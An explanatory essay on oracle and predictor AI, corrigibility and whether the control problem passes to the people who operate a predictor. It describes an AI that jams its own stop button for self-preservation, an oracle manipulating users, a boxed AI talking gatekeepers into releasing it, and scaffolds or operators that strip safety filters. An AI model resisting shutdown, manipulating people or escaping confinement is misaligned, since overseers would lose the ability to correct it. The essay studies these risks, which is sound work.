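# Human operators with predictive oracles: whether the control problem moves to the people who hold the predictor

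## What goal-free predictors promise, and what they leave to their users

In AI safety research, a *predictor*, or *oracle*, is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities or explanations and takes no other action. A weather model is a narrow example. Safety researchers mostly discuss predictors that could answer questions on any subject, such as whether a drug will work, whether a bill will pass, or how a rival government will react to a blockade. A predictor's *operators* are the people who decide what to ask it and what to do with its answers.

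An *agent* chooses actions for their effects and would choose differently if the effects were different. A firm that cuts prices to drive out a competitor is an agent, and so is software that books and rebooks flights until a trip fits the budget. Much of the interest in predictors arises because a capable agent has reason to keep people from switching it off.

### The shutdown problem

Suppose a machine runs a container port, with the goal of unloading as many containers as possible by evening. It will unload 900 if nobody stops it, but only 400 if the port manager presses the stop button at noon. Jamming the button would take as long as unloading ten containers. If the chance that the manager presses the button is *p*, the machine can expect to unload 900 − 500*p* containers if it leaves the button alone and 890 if it jams it. Jamming the button therefore gives a higher expected count whenever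 *p* exceeds 2 per cent.

Self-preservation would serve this machine's goal, even though nobody programmed it in and the machine need not fear anything. The same would be true if the goal involved cured patients or proved theorems instead of containers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore treat self-preservation and power-seeking as subgoals that are likely to emerge from almost any goal.

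*Correction* here means any outside decision to stop, limit or redirect a system, and *corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and not interfere with it. *Technical shutdownability* is a narrower property that concerns only the machine, which must stop when the authorised person orders it to and must not have acted to prevent the order. The port machine has neither corrigibility nor technical shutdownability.

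A pure predictor seems to have these properties without being specially designed for them. Suppose a user asks for the chance of rain tomorrow and it returns 0.7. If the user adds that the predictor's owner will switch it off tonight, the answer should still be 0.7, because the shutdown does not affect the rain and the predictor is not accumulating a score that a shutdown would cut short.

### From the boxed oracle to Scientist AI

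The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

They thought the danger lay mostly in the machine, a finished superintelligence that people had locked in a box and that might have bad goals of its own. A follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), reviewed possible safeguards: no moving parts, answers limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", a reset after every run, and several slightly different oracles that cannot communicate and so would struggle to agree on a lie. Armstrong did not think a box was enough. In informal trials, the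 researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI against human gatekeepers, who stood to receive ten dollars for keeping him in, and he persuaded them to release him in three of five.

Armstrong still thought a safe oracle much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, because people could more easily agree on what "safe" means. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to imprint different values on an autonomous AI, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. Because that definition includes no group's values, an oracle that meets it will serve whichever group holds it. Armstrong acknowledged only in passing that owners might use oracles selfishly or destructively, before returning to the machine itself. He also noted that an oracle could become so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off", an obstacle to correction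 that could arise without any scheming by the oracle.

Bostrom gave the operators more attention in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the online reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, he sorted possible AIs into "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign pursues broad aims under an open-ended mandate. The oracle is the easiest of these to confine, though even its simple goal needs care, since an oracle that aims at high accuracy over all future questions has a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. (Bostrom's remedy was to give it one question, end the run, and start afresh for the next.)

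Bostrom also saw that the castes can imitate one another. An oracle asked for the easiest way to get a command executed could return step-by-step instructions or the source code for a genie. An oracle that works as intended might therefore give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, legitimately or not. A sovereign, for all its dangers, could in principle give no person special influence over the outcome. On Bostrom's account, then, an oracle is easier to confine than a sovereign but may offer less protection against its owner.

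In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his co-authors revived the idea with a proposal called *Scientist AI*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions from those theories, and both represent uncertainty explicitly. They envisioned using it to help human scientists, check the proposed actions of untrusted AI agents, and assist research on smarter AI. Bengio wants a training method that makes an AI very unlikely to develop goals, whereas Armstrong and Bostrom asked how to contain one that might already have them.

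### Why the predictor should have no stake in outcomes

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, set out the argument formally, in three parts, in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they may pick up the wants expressed in it. To prevent this, Bengio and his co-authors would start by labelling each statement in the training data with its source. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, the dataset records that the Society stated this, and when, which is true. Whether the Earth does so is a separate, unobserved statement, to which the predictor must assign its own probability (a negligible one, since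 the claim fits so badly with everything else). Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements enter as plain fact. The predictor would treat a letter in which someone begs not to die as evidence about its writer, not as text to imitate.

Next comes the target of training. Let *D*ₙ be the fixed dataset of *n* records and *P*₀ the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. For a question *y* in context *x*, the right answer is the Bayesian posterior:

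*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

This posterior, *P*ₙ, is the prior updated on the data. Training minimises a penalty that reaches zero only when the predictor's answer equals *P*ₙ on every question. Each question therefore has one number that training treats as correct, and the formula has no term for what happens after somebody reads it. The number can still be wrong about the world if the data are thin or the prior is poor. "Honest" in this paper means faithful to the posterior, which is a weaker requirement than being right.

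The last part is a ban on feedback, meaning that no step of training may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate one, because a version can score well by nudging events towards its own forecasts. People may still record the effects of deployed answers and use them as ordinary observations in a later training run. Later predictors would therefore learn from a world that earlier ones had helped to shape, but no training run would reward a predictor for shaping it.

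From these requirements Bengio and colleagues derive a bound. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set threshold. At any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could enrich the share a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. Those figures are only an illustration. For the smallness of *R* the paper relies on the thought that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random variation rarely produces. For the smallness of *C* it relies on the ban on feedback: training has no signal that would lead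 it to the dangerous few. The algebra is the easy part, and a reader who doubts either premise gets little from the theorem. The labelling process, too, exists so far as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the predictor's own potential misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways" (SAI is Scientist AI). They also exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor. A *scaffold* is ordinary program code that sends questions to a predictor and turns its answers into outputs or actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, adversarial queries,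 deliberately skewed data, or the interaction of several predictors.

The safety filter offers some protection against bad users. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the filter estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. This works against a customer who reaches the predictor only through the scaffold, but much less against whoever runs the scaffold, who can redefine the harm, move the threshold or remove the filter. Bengio conceded in an interview recorded with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail".

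One might hope that accuracy itself would limit what operators can do, on the thought that a truthful forecast merely reports what was coming anyway. Often it does not. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5 per cent. If the figure is higher, they rush to withdraw and the probability becomes 95 per cent. Then 5 and 95 are both correct forecasts, each made true by its own publication. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast *q* as

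*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where *Q* is the predictor and "do" marks publication as an intervention in the world. An equation of this kind can have several solutions, as with the bank, or none. A forecast of heavy traffic that keeps drivers at home has none if every high figure empties the road and every low one fills it.

The 2025 proposal addressed the problem by having the predictor answer as if it did not exist or had no influence. The prediction then ignores the answer's own effects, but people in the actual world still read the answer. The 2026 design lets the predictor model the effects of publishing a forecast. When several forecasts are consistent with their own effects, the scaffold chooses among them under "explicit, audited criteria".

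A toy case in the paper shows how far the predictor's disinterest extends. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A predictor that satisfies the paper's symmetry condition can push the counter right at +3 only if it pushes equally hard to the left at −3. It therefore cannot drive the counter to +10 from every starting point, as an agent with that goal would, though it could still hold the counter at zero. The scaffold's criteria carry no such restriction. Somebody has to write them, and an operator who has bet against the bank has a financial interest in whether the published forecast is 5 or 95.

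### Bengio's ranking of the dangers

In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio called a worldwide dictatorship built with advanced AI "probably even more likely" than loss of control to the machines. He described a small group using AI to watch the population, shape opinion, remove opponents and build superior weapons, and said its rule would be harder to dislodge than the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He explained that he now sees a way to avoid loss of control, or at least the unintended kind.

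So the ranking changed largely because one of the two estimates fell. Bengio gave no figures and did not base the comparison on new evidence that power is concentrating faster. If Scientist AI fails in practice or arrives too late, as critics expect, the earlier ranking may well return. Bengio also directs LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI. His role is some reason to discount his confidence in the method, but hardly his worry about concentrated power, since that worry makes his own product look less sufficient. He had voiced it in January, when *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026) reported both his new optimism and his fear that a safe method could become "a tool of domination". LawZero had just appointed a board, partly to guard against that.

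A board of this sort is a small example of an *institutional check*, which is a rule, body or division of powers that lets people other than the operators detect, limit or stop what is happening. Whether predictors require such checks to do the job intended for the off-switch depends on three claims, each of which could be false.

The first claim is that the operators and their predictor, taken as one decision-making system (the *compound*), are an agent, although the predictor alone is not. Operators have goals, but a quarrelling committee may pursue no particular goal even with perfect forecasts.

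Second, a human operator with a predictor may resist correction, including the loss of the predictor. As in the port machine example, anyone who expects to achieve less after being stopped has an incentive to resist. But people also obey courts, leave office when their terms end, and sometimes welcome being overruled.

The third is that institutions would have to supply the means of correction that the off-switch supplied. The switch on a disinterested predictor should work, but the operators may be the ones who control it. In that case, correction needs an *overseer*, a person or body outside the compound of operators and predictor, with the authority to order a shutdown and some means of making the operators comply.

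## Whether operators and a predictor together form an agent

Whether operators and a predictor together form an agent depends partly on how "agent" is defined, since a loose enough definition would cover almost anything. Two definitions from outside the oracle debate are precise enough to apply, one from causal modelling and one from the philosophy of groups. Applying them gives conceptual evidence, which can show what follows if a board or ministry works in a certain way, but not how many boards or ministries work that way.

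### A causal test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test for agency, which is whether a system would change its policy (the rule that fixes what it does in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm passes because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

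Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. It therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If experimenters reduce the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it switches to the left. The mouse has to learn of the change because the test is about what a system does once it knows.

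Kenton and colleagues also cut causal links to find out what an agent wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. In their scheme, a decision responds to the world only because it has effects, so the mouse would stop adjusting to anything if its choice had no effects at all.

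A predictor's answers, like the rain forecast that is unaffected by tonight's shutdown, do not behave like this. However, training penalises bad estimates. An analyst who counts that penalty among the effects of an answer can describe the predictor as an agent, but one whose only aim is accuracy and which has no aim concerning the rain.

### Five directors and a ferry licence

Suppose a company holds the exclusive licence to run ferries to an island, and its five directors want to keep it. They think of three options and ask a predictor how likely the company is to hold the licence in ten years under each. The predictor gives 0.35 for cutting fares, 0.60 for ordering a new ship, and 0.80 for lobbying the ministry to write tender rules that no rival can meet, so they lobby.

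The ranking came from the predictor. Left to themselves, the directors might have put the new ship first. But the predictor did not choose lobbying. The directors drew up the list of actions, picked the outcome to ask about, and applied the rule that the highest number wins:

chosen action = the *a* that maximises *P*(licence kept | do(*a*))

Here *P* comes from the predictor and everything else from the directors. Changing the effects of the actions, or the goal, changes the choice:

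| Situation | Cut fares | Order a ship | Lobby | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The directors want to keep the licence | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Lobby |
| Same goal, but a new law disqualifies bidders who lobbied over the tender | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Order a ship |
| Original law, but the directors now want a million passengers a year | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Cut fares |

In the second row, the world has changed, so the predictor's answers have changed and the board has acted on the new answers. In the third row, only the directors' wishes have changed. If asked the original question again, the predictor would still give lobbying a 0.80 chance of saving the licence, even though nobody now wants it saved.

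A different decision rule can also change the choice, even if every probability stays the same. If the licence is worth 100 million and the three actions cost 1, 5 and 30 million, their expected net values are 34, 55 and 50 million, so directors who maximise expected net value should order the ship.

The compound therefore passes the causal test. Cutting links, as with the mouse, also shows its goal. If the ministry decided to award the licence by lot, the directors would stop paying lobbyists, so lobbying was only a means. If they would also give up a licence that earned nothing, then the licence was a means too, and their goal is profit. Kenton and colleagues warn that the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the diagram omits profit, the licence looks like the final goal. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to correct this company, because compensation may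 satisfy directors who want money but not directors who want to run the island's ferries.

### One agent or several

Something in the example adapts to its effects, but it might be only the directors. The nearest case in Kenton and colleagues' paper is actor-critic, a standard machine learning design in which a critic estimates the reward each action would bring and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed diagram shows two agents, a critic that aims for accurate estimates and an actor that aims only for a high one.

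The purpose of a system made up of an actor and a critic is to influence the reward, so it has an incentive to do so. A diagram that showed the critic as the only agent and treated the actor as part of the machinery would wrongly imply that the system had no such incentive. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with raising this case. They accept a coarser diagram, which merges actor and critic into one agent and does show the incentive, as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. Someone who examines only the predictor and treats its operators as a channel for its answers risks the same mistake as an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent.

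The parallel is imperfect. The directors are more of an agent than the actor, because they have an aim of their own, whereas the actor is trained only to do what the critic rates highly. The predictor is less of an agent than the critic, because the critic's score depends on rewards that its own output helped to bring about, and Bengio's training rules forbid that kind of feedback.

The causal method can also merge separate agents into one. It identifies a human and a robot that share a goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider an error and hope to fix. It might likewise identify five people who each wanted the ferry licence kept as one agent, even if they had never met.

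The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), define an agent as something that has representations of how things are, aims for how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group is an agent if its organisation gives it all of these as a group. The ferry board meets this definition. It adopts 0.80 as the figure it will act on, even if one director privately doubts it. It has passed a resolution to keep the licence, and it instructs managers to hire the lobbyists. Five strangers with the same wish are not a group agent, because they have no common figure, resolution or managers.

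The two accounts differ on what the agent includes. For List and Pettit, the agent is the board, and the predictor is one of the things it uses to form beliefs, like a company's financial records. In the coarse causal diagram, the agent is the board and the predictor together. On both accounts an agent pursues the licence, but neither attributes that aim to the predictor itself.

### The same loop in code

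A program can take the directors' place. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that bad actors could turn their non-agentic AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the observations that followed. Written as a scaffold, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the scaffold takes that action, given the record so far.
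3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the record and return to step 1.

The result is a policy. With *h* for the record and *G* for the goal, it is

π(*h*) = the *a* that maximises *P*(*G* | *h*, do(*a*))

In the 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues make the predictor stateless. It carries nothing over from one query to the next, so the scaffold has to keep the record as well as the goal. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division: the scaffold receives a goal, plans, and proposes actions such as deploying a software patch, while the predictor forecasts the consequences.

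Four lines of code can make an agent because the scaffold queries the predictor again at every turn. A thermostat also follows a simple rule, but if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count an installed thermostat as an agent, though they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. With the scaffold, once the record shows that the heater cools the room, the predictor's estimates change and step 3 selects something else. The predictor does the adapting, so the code can stay simple.

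Introducing his interview with Bengio, Wiblin says Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics had objected that people want agents and that Scientist AI is not one. Bengio's programme therefore relies on a predictor and a selection rule together forming an agent. Anyone who accepts this when the selection rule is code needs a reason to deny it when five directors go through the same four steps at a monthly meeting.

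The code is easier to oversee in one respect, because an auditor can read step 3. The directors may not have written down their criterion anywhere, and their minutes may record only that lobbying was "in the company's interest".

Someone still has to select an answer if the software does not. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with self-fulfilling forecasts like the one about the bank. It proposes an oracle that reports a set of answers, where Bengio's scaffold would release one. Whoever has to act on a single figure must then pick it from the set.

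### Generals, divided boards and refusals

By these standards, a general with a map is also an agent, because he would march elsewhere if the map showed a different bridge. The standards are easy to meet, and meeting them does not make something dangerous.

Whether an operator and a predictor together form an agent depends on how much the predictor contributes. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a matter of degree that rests on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A general deciding whether to cross a bridge has troops to command and wants to win. A map adds some knowledge, but he must still work out whether crossing will win the battle. A general-purpose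 predictor could give him the odds of victory for every crossing, leaving him little to contribute beyond the goal and the order to act.

A sharper objection is that the agent existed before the predictor and has only become more capable. That seems right for the ferry company, whose board had aims, beliefs and employees before it bought a predictor. It is then misleading to say that the control problem "moves" to such operators, because governments have always had to control companies, and the predictor only makes that problem larger. Oversight can still fail as a result, since a check that was adequate for a board relying on guesswork may not stop one that can compare twenty ways around it.

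The predictor might sometimes turn a group that was not an agent into one. For example, a board that never acted because its members could not agree on the facts may begin to act once they all accept the predictor's estimates. How often this would happen is an empirical question.

Directors who share the same facts may still have different aims, and a divided board may have no single aim for the predictor to serve. Suppose the ferry directors agree that they should lobby if and only if the licence is worth keeping and lobbying is a proper way to keep it. One director believes both things, two believe only that the licence is worth keeping, and two believe only that lobbying is proper. Each proposition then has a three-to-two majority, yet four of the five directors oppose lobbying. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Their best-known result is a proof that no voting rule that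 treats all members alike and all propositions alike can avoid such inconsistencies for every combination of views.

The directors disagree about what is worthwhile and proper, not about what will happen, so the predictor is little help and they need a procedure for deciding. They could vote on the two propositions and accept whatever follows, in which case the company lobbies against the wishes of four directors. Or they could let the chair decide. Without either procedure, the board may make decisions that serve no consistent aim and fail both tests of agency, although its members still pass them. If each director can consult the predictor privately, the company may contain five small compounds of director and predictor, with different aims.

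The last objection, that people can reject the predictor's answer, does not show that the compound is not an agent. A director may read 0.80, think the scheme corrupt, and vote against it, whereas the four-step scaffold lobbies unless somebody has written a rule against lobbying. But a board that rejects the route most likely to succeed because it is corrupt has a second aim besides keeping the licence, and its choices still depend on what its actions would do. A board that accepts every recommendation does the same thing as step 3, only more slowly. A board would fail the causal test only if it accepted and rejected answers without regard to their effects.

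So refusal affects how safe the compound is much more than whether it is an agent. The directors who framed the question are the least likely to refuse. Employees who must carry out the answer are more likely to, and their refusals belong with the institutional checks.

### The user in the tool-AI debate

Writers on AI safety have argued about the human user of such systems since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI. This software would work out how to serve a stated purpose and display the result, as a route planner does, and the user would decide whether to act on it. Under this proposal the user is the safeguard, because nothing happens unless a person chooses to act on the result.

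Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the same year. His main point, according to Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, was that nobody knew how to build and operate an oracle safely either. *Superintelligence 15* reprints an older passage in which he argued that a powerful oracle needs goals just to decide how to think. He thought people overlook this because their own goals stay in the background when they answer a question. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" does not feel that he wants anything, although he wanted to answer and had bought a watch.

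Bengio's training method is an attempt to prove Yudkowsky wrong about the machine. If it fails, the combined system may include a second agent whose aims are not the operators'. According to the same reading guide, either the user or the machine has to care about the goals and direct the work towards them, so if the method succeeds in producing a disinterested predictor, that job stays with the user.

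The essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic argument in 2016. By Byrnes's account, he expected people to build agents even if safe oracles were available, because an AI that is allowed to act for itself does more, and does it better and faster. Keeping a human involved is then a disadvantage. One reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of high-frequency trading, where the profit can disappear while a human approves the trade. If Gwern is right, a board of directors that consults a predictor is an unstable arrangement, and competition will push it to let software make the selection.

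Byrnes himself thought that the argument about coordination pointed the other way. He was worried about the rogue employee. Given an AI agent that asks for permission before acting, such a person could easily delete the part that asks. Turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though he admitted that the barrier was "probably not that high". He also wanted a rule that outside auditors could verify: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.)

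The ferry directors fully comply with that rule, because the figure 0.80 only appears on a screen and people do the lobbying. Bengio's four-step loop also suggests that the barrier is low for whoever runs the predictor, as opposed to a customer with restricted access. Byrnes called his rule one ingredient among other control and governance measures, and in 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The post is still useful because it separates two dangers. A ban on AI agents may stop an employee from releasing one, but it does nothing about a user who can carry out his plans without one.

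### Where people differ from an AI agent

Even if the operators and the predictor together form an agent, most of what is known about controlling people still applies to the human part of it. The directors probably want money, standing or security, and rivals and regulators can guess as much because these motives are familiar. It is harder to guess what goal an AI agent has learnt. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level, so collecting the coin and reaching the end looked like the same goal in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

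Human operators can have terrible motives, even if those motives are familiar. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on *Superintelligence 15*, imagined a narcissistic and aggressive man in charge of an oracle and gave Stalin as an example. He argued that such men are far from rare and that the institutions around them restrain most of them. Naff thought this counted against the oracle, despite its apparent safety, and in favour of a machine that could refuse a genocidal command.

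The causal test explains why institutions can influence people by punishing them. Anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects will respond to a penalty, provided it knows about the penalty and minds it. The new law in the ferry example worked this way, and the board gave up lobbying. Legislators know that directors mind fines, disqualification and prison, but they don't know what an arbitrary AI agent would mind. Bengio and colleagues point out that such an agent may also be able to copy itself onto as many machines as its computing resources allow.

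A predictor can weaken the threat of punishment as well as respond to it. Directors who fear a fine of 40 million, and put the chance of paying it at one half, face an expected cost of 20 million. If the predictor estimates the chance at only 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to 2 million, and the same law deters them far less. The prediction could equally show that they had underestimated the risk. Whether they would also resist losing the predictor depends on their incentives.

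People can also be open to argument, and shareholders can replace a board that won't listen. Replacing the board removes the old directors' ambitions and loyalties but may leave the company's aim in place. New directors who inherit the predictor and the resolution to keep the licence will find that lobbying still has a 0.80 chance of success.

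## Why operators may resist losing the predictor: formal models

Operators who would rather keep their predictor may still give it up when a court orders them to. With formal models, we can work out how much operators would lose by complying and how large a penalty would have to be to outweigh that loss, but not which operators will comply.

### What a forecast is worth to one decision-maker

Suppose the ferry company's directors must decide whether to order a new ship before they know if demand will be high or low. They think the two are equally likely. The ship will earn 30 million if demand is high and lose 20 million if it is low. Without a forecast, they expect 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 million from ordering and nothing from waiting, so they order.

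Now suppose the directors have a predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time. If it forecasts high demand, the ship is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 million, so they order it. If it forecasts low demand, the ship is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10 million, so they don't. Each forecast comes up half the time, so their expected payoff is 10 million, compared with 5 million without the predictor. A predictor that was right only 55 per cent of the time would add nothing, because the directors would order the ship whatever it forecast. It would not lower their expected payoff either, since they could ignore it.

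This holds even if the directors don't want the company to prosper. Suppose the decision is made by one director who secretly works for a rival and gains whatever the company loses. Without a forecast, his best choice is not to order, which gains him nothing. With the predictor, he orders only when it forecasts low demand, and his expected gain is 5 million. The predictor is therefore worth 5 million to him as well.

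The statistician David Blackwell generalised this idea in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, people with the first can achieve any expected result that people with the second can. He proved that this holds whenever the second source is equivalent to the first with random noise added. The directors, for instance, could turn their 80 per cent forecasts into 68 per cent forecasts by reversing one in five at random, and would then expect 7 million from the ship decision instead of 10 million. Anyone with the better forecasts can imitate the worse ones in this way, so having the better ones cannot lower the highest expected payoff they can achieve.

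Blackwell also proved the converse when there are only two possible states of the world. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes and then removes that restriction.

If an overseer takes the predictor away without replacing it, the operators are left with strictly less information. By Blackwell's result, a lone decision-maker cannot benefit from this loss, whatever their aims, although some operators will lose nothing because the forecasts never changed what they did. Replacing the predictor could help some operators and hurt others, because many pairs of information sources cannot be ranked, each being better for some decisions. For example, the ferry directors might gladly accept a predictor that is worse on politics but better on demand, while a political party might fight the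 exchange.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker updates probabilities correctly. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states it in modern terms for "every Bayesian decision maker". Directors who treated a 55 per cent accurate predictor as if it were 80 per cent accurate could do worse with it than without it. The theorem also assumes that the information costs nothing and that nobody else changes their behaviour because the directors have it. A shipyard that learns of the forecast, for example, may raise its price.

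### Foreknowledge that other people lack

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, studied what happens when many people trade and only some of them know the future. He imagined a community of identical people who live on corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 if it is poor. They can trade claims, which are promises to deliver corn next year only if the harvest turns out a certain way. A claim to one unit after a good harvest trades for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit after a poor harvest trades for 0.5.

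Suppose one person learns privately that the harvest will be good. Her claims to 80 units of corn in a poor harvest will pay nothing, but nobody else knows that, so she sells them for 40 units of present corn. She uses the 40 units to buy claims to 133 units of good-harvest corn, and next year she has 333 units instead of 200. She can do still better by first putting her whole wealth into good-harvest claims at 0.3 units of present corn each, then announcing the news, which raises their price to 0.5.

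Hirshleifer measured each outcome by expected utility, using the logarithm of the corn a person eats each year. The last column below converts his figures into the percentage increase in corn in both years that would be equally valuable.

| Who knows next year's harvest | Expected utility | Equivalent extra corn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.537 | none |
| One person, who rearranges her own consumption | 10.210 | 40% |
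| One person, who speculates first | 10.883 | 96% |
| Everybody | 9.537 | none |

If everybody knows, prices change at once and nobody gains, because the community still has the same amount of corn to eat. One person's foreknowledge does not add any corn either, so her gain comes entirely from the people she trades with.

The result is better when people can also decide what to produce. If everybody learns that the harvest will be good, they can stop making investments that pay off only after a poor one, and the community ends up with more corn. Private news doesn't lead to this improvement, because as long as the old prices hold, the informed person does best by investing for the poor harvest she knows won't come and selling the claims to people who don't know. Even in this case, private foreknowledge is worth far more to her than public foreknowledge.

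Operators might therefore resist publication of the forecasts as well as removal of the predictor. In the trading example, the informed person's result falls from 10.210 to 9.537 whether the overseer takes away her forecasts or gives them to everyone. Hirshleifer's speculator wants her information made public, but only after she has placed her bets, so she cares most about controlling the timing.

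Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge of facts that time will reveal to everyone from discovery of facts that stay hidden until someone finds them. His example of discovery was an alloy with a melting point high enough for cheap thermonuclear power. A general predictor would supply both. The ferry directors may use it to outmanoeuvre a rival, but a hospital may use it to find a treatment that nobody would otherwise have found. Operators who argue that the public would lose from a shutdown may therefore be right, even if they also have a private reason to say so.

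A person can make only so much money from foreknowledge. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, spent years defending his patent with little success. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney might have profited instead by betting on the price of cotton land, since he knew before anyone else what his machine would do. But Whitney could bet only the money he had or could raise, and other events might have moved prices against him. A shortage of money would limit wealthy operators much less.

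### Why an uncertain robot keeps its off-switch

Information can also be a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either permits the plan or switches the robot off.

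Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The human knows which it is. The robot's three options then have these expected values:

act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

switch itself off: 0

wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the human blocks the plan only when it is harmful. The robot gains 6 by leaving the off-switch alone, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good. The robot therefore has a motive to keep its overseer for the same kind of reason that operators have to keep their predictor.

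The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is still better than acting as long as *e* is below 46 per cent. The paper's own model of error is more realistic, since it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

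Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of permitting the plan rises with the plan's true value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement. The second term is what the robot would lose if somebody overruled it at random.

A robot that is certain of its plan's value has nothing to learn from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot will defer to the human only if it expects the human never to choose wrongly. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the toddler an off-switch.

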